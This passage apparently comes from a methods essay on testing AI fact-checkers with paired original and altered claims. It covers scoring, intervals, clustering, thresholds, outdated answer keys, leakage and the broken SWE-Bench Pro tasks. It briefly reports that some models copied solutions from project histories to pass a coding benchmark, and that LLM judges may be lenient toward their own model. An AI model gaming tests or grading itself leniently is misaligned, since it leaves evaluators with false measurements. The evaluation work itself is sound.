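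The averages for individual models are harder to interpret. Gemini caught 6 points more of its own errors than the other judges did, while GPT-5.4 and Grok each caught nearly 4 points fewer of theirs. Gemini also caught more errors than the other judges in the other models' answers, so its figure doesn't show that it judges its own answers more strictly than others'. Its higher catch rate raises its own figure and lowers the other two, but these effects largely cancel out in the overall average.

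### When the label is narrower than the judge's task

Judges also flagged answers that supposedly did not contain the planted error, and the automatic scoring counted these flags as false alarms. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 of these flags by hand and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the answer did contain the planted error, and one case was unclear.

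The label recorded whether an answer contained the planted error, but the judges were told to flag any factual error. One answer avoided a planted error about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with a lease accounting change that the source attributed to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Grok flagged the answer, and the scoring counted this against Grok.

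Only one person did the review, and the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12 per cent even though the sample of 25 contained no false alarms. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat every unexpected flag as a mistake.

It also complicates the reassuring result about leniency. When answers did not contain the planted error, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (interval from −6.6 to −2.0). Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to the mismatch between label and task. The mismatch explains why correct flags counted as false alarms, but not why judges raised fewer of them on their own model's answers. If most of these flags were correct, judges may have missed real errors in their own model's answers, which would be a form of leniency. The gap disappeared when the researchers excluded refusals, reports of conflicting evidence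 and unrelated answers, so any leniency seems to be limited to those kinds of answers.

For the deposit rule, suppose the original claim wrongly includes houseboats, and the tester alters it by dropping the exception for rent. A checker that returns "contradicted" for the original is right, but an answer key based only on the exception lists "supported". The tester can prevent this by verifying the whole original claim, as in step 2, or by asking the checker about the exception alone.

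### Control edits that change the claim

Control edits can also be invalid, by changing a claim's meaning. Replacing "within 30 days" with "within a month" can change the deadline, because February has only 28 or 29 days. A checker that changes its verdict may be responding correctly to that difference, but the tester will record a failure.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how much such items can distort a result. They used rewrites that were supposed to preserve a false claim, and counted how often a checker that had correctly rejected the original no longer rejected the rewrite. Let $c_i$ be 1 if this happened for item $i$, and $h_i$ be 1 if the rewrite still made the original claim. For $N$ items, the two rates are

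$$\text{all rewrites} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{valid rewrites only} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i h_i.$$

In the most extreme case, the failure rate fell from 78.40 per cent (294 of 375 items) to 0.27 per cent (one item). Nearly all the apparent failures came from rewrites that no longer made the original claim.

In another comparison, removing rewrites that were too unlike the original lowered the rate only from 41.1 to 40.3 per cent, whereas counting only valid rewrites lowered it to 2.1 per cent. A similarity filter can miss invalid rewrites because two sentences can be almost identical and still give different years. Cen and colleagues instead split each claim into its parts and checked whether every part still followed from the rewrite. This method agreed with human judgements on 87.5 per cent of 400 pairs. However, people judged about one in five of the rewrites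 it accepted to be invalid, so it can reduce the reviewers' work but not replace them.

Long texts are especially hard to reword without changing their claims. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), researchers tried to do this with 28 whole scientific papers, and none of the rewrites passed the checks. The rewrites kept the numbers but changed hedges or confused the original papers' aims with their results. When the researchers edited single paragraphs instead, 70.5 per cent of those they could check passed. A model from a second company agreed with the first checker on 86.6 per cent of a sample, so the two are fairly consistent, though both could be wrong.

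### Surface cues

Even a valid item can reveal which copy the tester altered. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and found that 34 per cent did not fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8 per cent sounded obviously machine-written. All the review systems did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. Cues like these may be part of the reason, but real mistakes may also be more subtle.

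The alterations of the deposit rule have more regular cues, because each kind changes the sentence in the same way every time. A checker could score well on exception drops by returning "contradicted" whenever a claim lacks the word "unless". To expose this, the tester needs claims with the same feature and a different verdict:

| Alteration | Possible cue | Control with the same cue | Correct verdict |
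|---|---|---|---|
| Negation flip | "It is false that" | It is false that State A's deadline is 60 days. | Supported |
| Scope flip (place) | The claim names State B | The same claim, after adding a State B statute that sets the same rule | Supported |
| Scope flip (time) | The date differs from the one in the source | In State A in March 2025, a landlord had to return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owed rent. | Supported |
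| Exception drop | No "unless" | A claim without "unless" about a rule that has no exceptions | Supported |
| Omission | Only two types of home | The same list, with a source that covers only flats and houses | Supported, with no flag |

Suppose a checker returns "contradicted" for 95 of 100 claims that had an exception removed. If it also returns "contradicted" for 90 of 100 matched deletions, all of which the source supports, it is mostly reacting to the deletion. If it does so for only three, it has probably compared the exceptions with the source.

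The more closely a control matches the alteration, the clearer the result. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gives an unusually strict example, using 33 claims by a Qwen model. The model changed all 33 to "not established" when given evidence that ruled them out, but changed none when given a message with the same format, position and length but no information. The researchers also varied which kind of evidence each of the codes A, B and C stood for, so that the model could not rely on a particular letter.

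A tester can look for cues before running any model. *EditPropBench* (2026) reports a similar check, in which researchers scored unchanged, empty and evasive responses to make sure that these earned no undeserved credit. For the deposit rule, a tester can write a short program that never reads the source and returns "contradicted" if a claim contains "it is false that" or lacks "unless". If the program does well, the battery needs more controls.

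Running a real checker without the source can reveal cues the tester hasn't thought of. For claims about actual states, a high score might also come from knowledge of the law. State A is invented, so a checker that can tell supported claims about it from contradicted ones without the source must be relying on the wording or on assumptions about what such laws usually say.

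## Scoring the battery

A tester has to score altered claims together with their originals, because a checker that rejects everything scores 100 per cent when tested only on claims with dropped exceptions. That checker gets every original wrong, so it is never right on both copies of a pair. Safety tests have the same problem with refusals, because a model that refuses every sensitive request looks safe if all the requests are harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on such tests, therefore recommends adding harmless requests.

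### Four measures

Take $n$ pairs in which the alteration changes the correct verdict. For pair $i$, let $o_i$ be 1 if the system is right on the original and 0 if it isn't, let $a_i$ be the same for the altered copy, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the system gives the two copies different verdicts. The battery also has $m$ control pairs, in which the correct verdict stays the same. The measures are:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i a_i \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

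$$\text{false-flip rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \ \text{(control pairs)} \qquad \text{change rate among originally correct items} = \frac{\sum_i o_i c_i}{\sum_i o_i}$$

In an omission check, the flag counts as part of the verdict, so "supported" and "supported, with a flag" are different.

Suppose that every original is supported and repeats the source word for word, every altered copy is contradicted, and the control edits reword the originals. Five simple checkers would get these scores, in per cent:

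| What the checker does | Originals right | Altered copies right | Pair accuracy | Flip rate | False-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps "supported" and "contradicted" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects any wording that differs from the source | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judges every claim correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

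Pair accuracy reveals the first three, but only the control edits reveal the fourth, so a tester needs at least pair accuracy and the false-flip rate.

The change rate among originally correct items helps explain a low pair accuracy. It leaves out pairs where the system misjudged the original and shows how often the alteration changed the system's judgment in the rest. It is less suitable for ranking systems, because each system is scored only on the originals it judged correctly. A weak system that gets only the easiest originals right may have a higher change rate than a strong one.

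### What two separate accuracies leave open

Suppose a checker is right on 90 of 100 originals and 60 of the 100 altered copies. If it is right on both copies of $x$ pairs, the rest of the table follows:

| | Altered copy right | Altered copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | $x$ | $90 - x$ | 90 |
| Original wrong | $60 - x$ | $x - 50$ | 10 |

None of these counts can be negative, so $x$ is between 50 and 60. In general, with accuracy $a$ on the originals and $b$ on the altered copies,

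$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \ \leq\ \text{pair accuracy} \ \leq\ \min(a, b).$$

The exact figure requires the results for each item, which many papers don't publish.

If the errors on the two halves were unrelated, the expected pair accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) turns this kind of comparison into a measure called relative consistency. It is the share of all the ways of distributing a model's correct answers among the items that would give the same number of correct pairs or fewer. In one example, a model with 130 correct answers out of 200 and 45 correct pairs scores 93 per cent, while another with 150 correct answers and 55 correct pairs scores 37 per cent. The second model is better to use, but the first gets more correct pairs than its accuracy would suggest.

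Their calculation treats all items as equally difficult, which matters if the altered copies are harder, as in the example with 90 and 60. Using the pooled total of 150 correct answers, it would allow up to 75 correct pairs, although the true maximum is 60. It would also put the number expected by chance at about 56, whereas the two separate accuracies give 54. A checker with 55 correct pairs would therefore look slightly worse than chance when it is slightly better.

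Gardner and colleagues tested a grammar-analysis program on pairs of sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where "with" belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The program's accuracy was 64.7 per cent on the originals and 46.0 per cent on the altered sentences. It got both sentences right in only 17.3 per cent of pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have given about 30 per cent. The program seems to have tended to attach "with" to the same word whatever followed, which gets exactly one sentence in a pair right.

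### Level accuracy, different answers

*PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar measure to edits that should leave the answer unchanged. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from four subjects in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, reworded them and changed their format. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the six models, answered both versions correctly for only 55.5 per cent of the questions. Guessing evenly among $k$ options would get both versions right $1/k^2$ of the time, which is 6.25 per cent for four options and about 11 per cent for a checker choosing among three verdicts.

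Li and colleagues' separate results for each edit show why a tester shouldn't just compare total accuracy before and after. When they reversed the order of the options, Gemini 1.0 Pro's average accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points. Yet the model again answered correctly only 80 per cent of the questions it had originally got right, and new correct answers made up for the ones it lost.

The paper concludes that the original questions overestimate GPT-4's knowledge by 25.8 points. Some of that gap may come from the edits. The combined edit also asked models to judge every option instead of choosing one, and GPT-4-turbo's most common new mistake was selecting extra options. Human raters gave the reworded college mathematics questions average scores of 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5 for preserving the original, below the paper's threshold of 4.

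### Intervals

A different set of 100 pairs would have given a somewhat different score. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ independent items, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. For 60 correct altered copies out of 100, it runs from about 50 to 69 per cent.

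The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same result here but fails at the extremes. If a checker gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of 100 to 100 per cent, while Wilson's gives 84 to 100 per cent. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the familiar 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests, and point out that a large benchmark made of different tasks is really several small ones. A battery with 100 pairs for each of four alterations therefore needs four separate intervals.

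### Repeated runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same claim, so it makes sense to run each pair several times and average the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this helps. If $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance between items, $V_{\text{runs}}$ the average variance between runs of the same item, and $K$ the number of runs, the variance of the average score is

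$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Running each item twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Running 100 pairs ten times is therefore less precise than running 1,000 pairs once.

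Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more stable, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between items.

The rule for combining runs also has to be the same for every system. Averaging avoids the distortions caused by requiring only one success or requiring every run to succeed. Suppose a checker catches a dropped exception in 20 per cent of runs. If one success in ten runs is enough to pass, its chance of passing is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. If all ten runs have to succeed, a checker that is right in 90 per cent of runs passes only 35 per cent of the time.

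### Several alterations of one passage

A tester can write a negation flip, a scope flip, an exception drop and an omission for the same deposit rule. If the statute is hard to read, a checker may fail all four, so the four results contain less information than results from four different statutes. The interval then has to treat each passage as a cluster. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on pair $i$ from passage $c$ and $\bar s$ for the overall average, Miller's clustered standard error can be written as

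$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

and the 95 per cent interval is $\bar s \pm 1.96 \times SE$.

Suppose 100 pairs come from 25 passages, with four pairs each. A checker gets all four right for ten passages, two for another ten, and none for the other five. Its pair accuracy is 60 per cent, and the clustered interval runs from 45 to 75 per cent. Ignoring the clusters would give about 50 to 70 per cent.

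The size of the correction depends on the material. In Miller's real results, correcting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, but raised it by only 10 per cent on another, RACE-H. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered interval was too narrow for small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters was reliable. A tester should add new passages before adding more alterations of existing ones.

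Reworded copies of one claim are also clustered. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from existing results. The bootstrap draws whole questions, so all paraphrases of a question stay together.

### Comparing two systems

If two systems judge the same pairs, the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If only system A is right on $b$ pairs and only system B is right on $c$ pairs, the test statistic is

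$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. When $b + c$ is small, it is better to calculate the exact probability of such an uneven split if each of these pairs were equally likely to favour either system. The two cases below have the same overall scores, 60 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B:

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | $\chi^2$ | Exact p |
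|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 5.0 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.15 |

The 10-point difference is fairly convincing in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second. Having different judges assess the same answer gives the same advantage.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the tester ignores the pairing and runs each model once, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing the results or averaging repeated runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

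McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs come from the same passage, the tester can instead apply the clustered formula to the difference between the two systems' scores on each pair.

To plan the number of pairs, let $\delta$ be the smallest difference worth detecting and $V_d$ the variance of the differences between the systems' scores. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting $\delta$ at the 5 per cent level, Miller's formula gives

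$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V_d}{\delta^2}.$$

If the systems disagree on a fifth of the pairs, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 independent pairs *for each alteration*.

Comparing many systems produces false discoveries. Four systems make six pairs, and comparing each pair on four alterations takes 24 tests. If all the systems were equally good, about one of those tests would be significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a single model for such comparisons that accounts for both shared questions and clusters. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered intervals and corrected comparisons from a table of per-item results.

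### Thresholds and false alarms

A checker that gives a score from 0 to 10 needs a threshold below which it flags a claim. Raising the threshold catches more errors and also flags more sound claims. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims have lost an exception and the other 950 are sound:

| Flag if the score is below | Altered claims flagged (per cent) | Sound claims flagged (per cent) | Errors caught | False alarms |
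|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| 7 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 95 |
| 9 | 90 | 40 | 45 | 380 |

These results all come from the same checker, so a developer who reports that detection has risen from 40 to 90 per cent may have changed only the threshold. A new prompt can have the same effect, as it did with the judges of clinical notes. To show a real improvement, a tester can compare the detection rates of two checkers at the same false-alarm rate. The tester should also choose the thresholds on separate items, because a threshold tuned on the test items will make a checker look better than it is.

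False alarms also distort the scores of an answering model if a checker grades it. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of wrong answers, $TPR$ the share of wrong answers that the checker flags and $FPR$ the share of correct answers that it flags. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains for safety tests, the expected error rate in the results is

$$TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

If 20 per cent of a model's answers are wrong and the checker has a $TPR$ of 80 per cent and an $FPR$ of 10 per cent, the model appears to be wrong 24 per cent of the time. If a second model is equally accurate but writes in a style that raises the checker's $FPR$ to 20 per cent, it appears to be wrong 32 per cent of the time. A tester should therefore check a sample of each model's graded answers by hand.

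### One score or four

Suppose two checkers have these pair accuracies, in per cent:

| | Negation flips | Scope flips | Exception drops | Omissions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 98 | 94 | 92 | 36 | 80 |
| Checker B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The average doesn't show that A misjudges almost two thirds of the omission pairs. Scores also varied by type of change when Gardner and colleagues altered questions from DROP. The model they tested scored 54 on the altered questions overall, but 68 on those with an extra step of reasoning and 47 on those with a changed order of events.

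There are still good arguments for a composite score. Someone who has to choose one checker must combine the four results somehow, and a published formula is better than an unstated preference. A composite uses more pairs, so its interval is usually narrower than the interval for a single score. Reporting a composite also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the best of the four scores.

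However, a composite score depends on the mix of items. If the battery had 400 negation pairs, 100 each for scope and exceptions, and 50 for omissions, A would get 92 per cent of all pairs right and B would still get 80. Negation pairs are the easiest to generate automatically, so this imbalance could easily arise by accident. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter from the same textbook, describes how to reweight a test to match the mix in actual use. This corrects the average only if the system performs as well on each kind of item in use as in the test.

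I think the profile should be the main result, with the number of pairs and the interval for each score. Anyone who adds a composite should also publish its weights and the lowest of the four scores. A buyer can also set a minimum score for each alteration, such as 70 per cent, which B would pass and A would fail.

### Weighting by harm

With equal weights, a missed negation counts as much as a missed omission. A reader who knows a little about deposits may notice an answer has reversed the rule, but a tenant in a mobile home has no reason to suspect a list is incomplete. With weights of 1 for negation and scope, 2 for exceptions and 4 for omissions, A's average falls to 65 per cent while B's stays at 80. With weights of 4 for negation, 2 for scope and 1 for exceptions and omissions, A scores 88.5 per cent and beats B.

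The choice of weights can therefore decide the ranking, much as the TIDE benchmark's rule on dates can put a wrong answer above a helpful one. The tester should set the weights for a particular group of users before seeing any results. They should reflect how often each error occurs in use and how much damage it does.

The cost of false alarms belongs in the calculation too. Suppose that each missed exception costs a tenant £500. Using the three thresholds from before, the total cost for 1,000 claims would be:

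| Flag if the score is below | If a false alarm costs £10 | If a false alarm costs £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £15,190 | £16,900 |
| 7 | £10,950 | £19,500 |
| 9 | £6,300 | £40,500 |

The threshold of 9 is the best choice if someone can dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the statute. If each false alarm requires a lawyer's opinion, the threshold of 5 is better, even though it misses 30 of the 50 errors.

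## Keeping the battery standard over time and across users

A checker's pair accuracy on dropped exceptions might rise from 70 per cent one year to 85 per cent the next because the checker improved, or because the tester rewrote the prompt, replaced the hardest items or switched to a more lenient judge. The rise is good evidence of improvement only if everything except the checker stayed the same.

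### What has to stay the same

A score depends on how the alterations are defined and on the items, answer key, prompt, tools, reasoning setting, model version, judge and scoring code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union issued through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and judges, but whether the prompt and settings must also match depends on the question. A buyer who wants to know which of two checkers works better with an existing prompt should give both that prompt. A researcher who wants to know how many dropped exceptions each checker can catch at best should tune the prompt for each, and those results shouldn't be ranked with the buyer's.

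Tuning requires items separate from those in the final test. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test, though it adds that absolute numbers matter more. For a battery with 100 pairs per alteration, that could leave only 20 for the final test, and a score of 80 per cent would then have an interval of 58 to 92 per cent. Writing extra items for tuning would be better.

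A model's name isn't enough to identify it, as the unexplained change in Claude Opus 4.6's scores between March and April showed. Companies that host the same model may also limit how much text it can read, or store its parameters less precisely to save money. Even at temperature 0, responses can vary because of how the host groups requests.

One way to catch such problems is to reproduce a known result before testing anything new. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes how its researchers first reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 on a coding benchmark. Each new user of the battery could do the same with an open model whose results are already public.

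Published results often lack the information needed for such a check. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting, usually the limit on response length or the temperature. The collection relies partly on leaderboards, which may have left out some settings given in the original publications.

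Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5 per cent. That cutoff doesn't account for random variation, and fewer than 2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so these figures don't reliably show how often results disagree in general. The differences are still a good reason to record the settings.

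### A reporting template

A short record like this one, with invented entries, should accompany every set of scores:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Battery | Legal edition, version 1.2.0 |
| Items | 100 pairs for each alteration and 100 control pairs, from 100 passages |
| Answer key | Law as of 1 September 2026, last checked on 20 September 2026 |
| System | Checker, with the exact model version, the host and the dates of the run |
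| Prompt | Full text attached, tuned on separate items |
| Tools | No search or internet access |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 1, at most 8,000 tokens per response |
| Runs | Five per item, averaged |
| Judge | None, because a program compares the verdicts |
| Scoring code | Identifier of the exact version |
| Failed responses | Three unreadable responses, counted as wrong |
| Results | Pair accuracy for each alteration and the false-flip rate, with intervals |
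| Tester | Name of the organisation and any commercial interest in the system |

If the system writes free-form answers, the judge's entry should give its model version, its prompt and how often it agrees with human markers. The tester should also keep every response and the judge's decision on it, so that someone else can rescore the responses.

### When the answer key goes out of date

An answer key can become wrong as facts change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took questions with changeable answers from five popular benchmarks. For each question, they compared the key's answer, a model's answer and the current answer, which they looked up with an automated web search in July 2025. One key still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

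For question $i$ out of $n$, let $y_i$ be the answer in the key, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. Let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The measures are:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat y_i \neq y_i]$$

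$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]\big)$$

Suppose the key still gives State A's deadline as 45 days after the change to 30. The item adds to the drift whatever the model answers, but the other two measures depend on the answer:

| Model's answer | Marked as | In fact | Adds to the misleading rate? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
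| 30 days | Wrong | Right | Yes | Raises it |
| 45 days | Right | Wrong | No | Lowers it |
| 21 days | Wrong | Wrong | No | None |

A positive gap therefore means that the outdated key costs the model more marks than it gives away. The gap was positive in 70 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark. Among the questions with changeable answers, the other results, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Released | Drift | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
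|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37.1 | 9.2 to 19.9 |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8 | 7.6 to 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2 | 9.5 to 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 36.9 | 8.1 to 23.1 |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28.3 | 10.5 to 22.5 |

These figures are probably too high. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so if the drift were 64 per cent, reversing every answer in its key would make the key more accurate. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate was 24.1 per cent and the drift was 24.2 per cent. These rates imply that the model gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key, which is hard to believe of a small model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the current answers from the search results, so its answers may have matched its own extraction errors. When people checked 105 of the extracted answers, about 10 per cent did not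 match the search evidence.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more outdated, but the evidence for this is weak. Natural Questions had the lowest drift although it is four years older than SelfAware.

An "as of" date on each item keeps the answer fixed when the law changes, provided the system receives the date with the question. The date doesn't protect against errors that were in the key from the start, such as the gaps in the Department of Labor's tables, or against a law that changes the rules retroactively. Someone also has to compare the key with the law from time to time, so the template has a separate entry for the last check.

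Items for checkers go out of date more slowly because each claim comes with its source. A claim that matches the 2020 version of the deposit rule is still "supported" by that version, even if the law has since changed. But an old source can mislead a model that is answering questions. When Qwen2.5 7B received BoolQ's supporting passages, its gap fell from +2.7 to −12.2 points, probably because it followed outdated text.

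### Public and private items

If the battery is public and never changes, anyone can repeat a test, inspect the items and compare new results with old ones. But the items can end up in a model's training data, and the model's score will then partly measure memory. This was one reason OpenAI stopped recommending the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated".

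Answers can also leak during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A model with web access could similarly find a published answer key.

Pairing each claim with an altered copy offers some protection against leaks. If only the original claim has leaked, a model that repeats the memorised verdict will get the altered copy wrong and fail the pair. This protection disappears if both versions have leaked.

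Private items are safer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Testing a hosted model also sends the items to the company that hosts it, so the tester needs an agreement about what the company may keep. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), launched a programme that avoids sending items to developers. They instead submit their models for testing on data that NIST keeps in a closed environment. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, so it's too early to say how well it works.

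Replacing the items regularly also limits leakage, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new items may be easier or harder. The battery can combine all these approaches:

| Part | Who can see it | How often it changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | Everyone | Never | Checking a new user's setup and comparing with old results |
| Anchor items | Only the organisation that runs the battery | Never, unless an item is faulty or has leaked | Linking one edition to the next |
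| Rotating items | Only that organisation, until the edition ends | Every edition | Testing with material that models haven't seen |

When the organisation retires a rotating item, it should retire every alteration of the same passage, because anyone who has read the published versions can work out most of the others.

### Linking editions with anchor items

Anchor items appear in two editions and show whether the new rotating items are harder than the old ones. A simple model of test scores gives each system $s$ an ability $\theta_s$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$:

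$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_s - b_i)}}.$$

In this model, if the items within each set are equally difficult, moving from one set to another multiplies every system's odds of being correct by the same factor. Suppose system B takes the 2027 edition and gets 70 per cent of the anchor pairs and 60 per cent of the new rotating pairs right. Its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, on the anchors and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, on the new pairs, so the factor is 1.5/2.33, or 0.64. System A took only the 2026 edition and got 80 per cent of the anchors right, giving it odds of 4. Multiplying those odds by the same factor gives expected odds of 2.57 on the new pairs, or a score of 72 per cent.

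This estimate needs many anchors. With only 50, system B's 70 per cent has an interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. The estimate can also go wrong if the anchors have leaked, because B's score on them will be too high and the new items will look harder than they are. Each type of alteration needs its own anchors, since a new set of omissions may be harder while the negations stay the same.

Running an old open model on both editions is a useful safeguard. A saved copy of its parameters stays the same, and if the model predates the battery, its training data can't include the items. Any difference between its scores must then come from the items, the test conditions or chance. However, different items may be difficult for newer models, so it is better to use several old models.

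NIST AI 800-3 describes more advanced methods. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to estimate how difficult individual items were and how well the models would do on questions beyond the fixed set. Difficulty estimates like these can help a tester choose replacement items that are about as hard as the originals.

### A popular benchmark with faulty tasks

Broken tasks are another reason, besides leakage, to change a benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation that July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating in an audit that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in the eight months before the audit.

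In each task, a model has to change a piece of software, and hidden tests check its work. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of all tasks) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. Based on their judgements, 249 tasks (34.1 per cent) were broken.

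The faults fell into four groups, which have close equivalents in a battery of altered claims:

| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Equivalent for the deposit rule |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the instructions don't mention. | The key accepts "30 days" but not "thirty days". |
| The instructions leave out a requirement. | The question doesn't say which year's law applies. |
| The tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. | The key checks the deadline but not the exception for rent. |
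| The instructions are misleading. | The question calls State B's statute the law of State A. |

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score more than about 73 per cent by the lower estimate, yet the best result was 80 per cent. Tests that check too little explain only part of the difference, because the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Models must also have passed some of the other broken tasks, perhaps through lucky guesses or because they had seen the original solutions.

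The audit may also have missed faults, because its detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the whole set, gives a lower figure. It estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks can't be solved, but it doesn't appear to include tasks that are too easy to pass.

The battery will probably need corrections too, and version numbers help users keep track of them. In the scheme that the International Network recommends, the first number changes with the design, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes:

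| Change to version 1.0.0 | New version | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a wrong verdict in the key or a bug in the scoring code | 1.0.1 | Score the saved responses again |
| Removing a faulty item | 1.1.0 | Recalculate the scores without it |
| Adding a new set of rotating items | 1.1.0 | Link the scores through the anchor items |
| Dropping the verdict "not established" | 2.0.0 | Start a new series |

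A change in the last number can still have a large effect, as the corrected software fault in *Confidently Wrong* showed.

### Rules for settling disputed answers

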